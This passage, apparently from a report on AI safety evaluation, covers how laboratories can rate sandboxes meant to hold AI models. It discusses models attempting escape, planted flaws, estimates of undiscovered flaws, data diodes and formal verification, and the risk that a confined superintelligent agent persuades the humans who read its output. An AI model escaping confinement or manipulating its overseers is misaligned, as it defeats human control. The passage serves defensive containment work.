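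Testers can also use AI. A professional with a capable agent may find things that neither would find alone, as in the trial by Yu and colleagues. The grade is then no longer purely human. It becomes something like "a professional with GPT-6 Astra for two weeks", and its meaning would change if the model changed. The laboratory can keep the grade repeatable by using one fixed version of the model and its tools as a reference.

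For models that attack by themselves, the hardest part is to interpret a failure. The laboratory can plant some flaws of varying difficulty and check how many the model finds. If it misses most of them, its failure to escape means little. Results from people and models can also be compared to estimate how many flaws both have missed. If people find *n*₁ flaws, the model finds *n*₂ and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

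*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If people find 8 flaws, the model finds 10, and 4 of these are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 10 / 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. This formula, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that the two searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Some flaws are usually harder to find than others, and those tend to escape both searches, so the true total is probably higher.

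Testing with today's model provides no direct evidence about a much stronger successor. To contain such a successor, some researchers prefer barriers whose strength doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that nobody needs to outsmart a superintelligent system if security rests on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. One example is a data diode, since no software can send a signal back through hardware that has no return path. Another is formal verification, in which engineers write down exactly what a component must never do, then prove mathematically that its design can't do it.

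Such a proof covers only the property that the engineers wrote down, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as described. It would not have helped at Irregular, where somebody left a connection open. It also doesn't cover the people who use the system. Gruetzemacher draws on earlier RAND work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who aimed to force a superintelligent agent onto routes with a substantial chance of failure or detection, such as persuading humans. The weakest point in a model's confinement would then be whoever reads its output and acts on it. A laboratory can reduce this risk by limiting what the model may send out and by having more than one person approve any risky action, but it would be hard to rate the resulting protection by the skill of attacker it could stop.

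Finally, every rating needs an expiry date. If a laboratory starts with a margin of *M* times in human hours, and horizons double every *D* months, growth uses up the margin in

*t* = *D* × log₂ *M*.

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a fourfold margin lasts a little over nine months. If a larger token budget alone turns out to raise the model's horizon by a factor of 3.4, about one month remains. Google's framework provides for testing more often or moving the alert thresholds if fast progress makes its safety buffer inadequate.

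A new permitted service, a major change to the hypervisor, or a public escape from the same software should end a rating immediately. The KVM escape of July 2026, for example, was a good reason to retest any sandbox that relied on KVM. OpenAI now thinks companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would be a natural time to check whether the ratings of the model and its sandbox are still valid.
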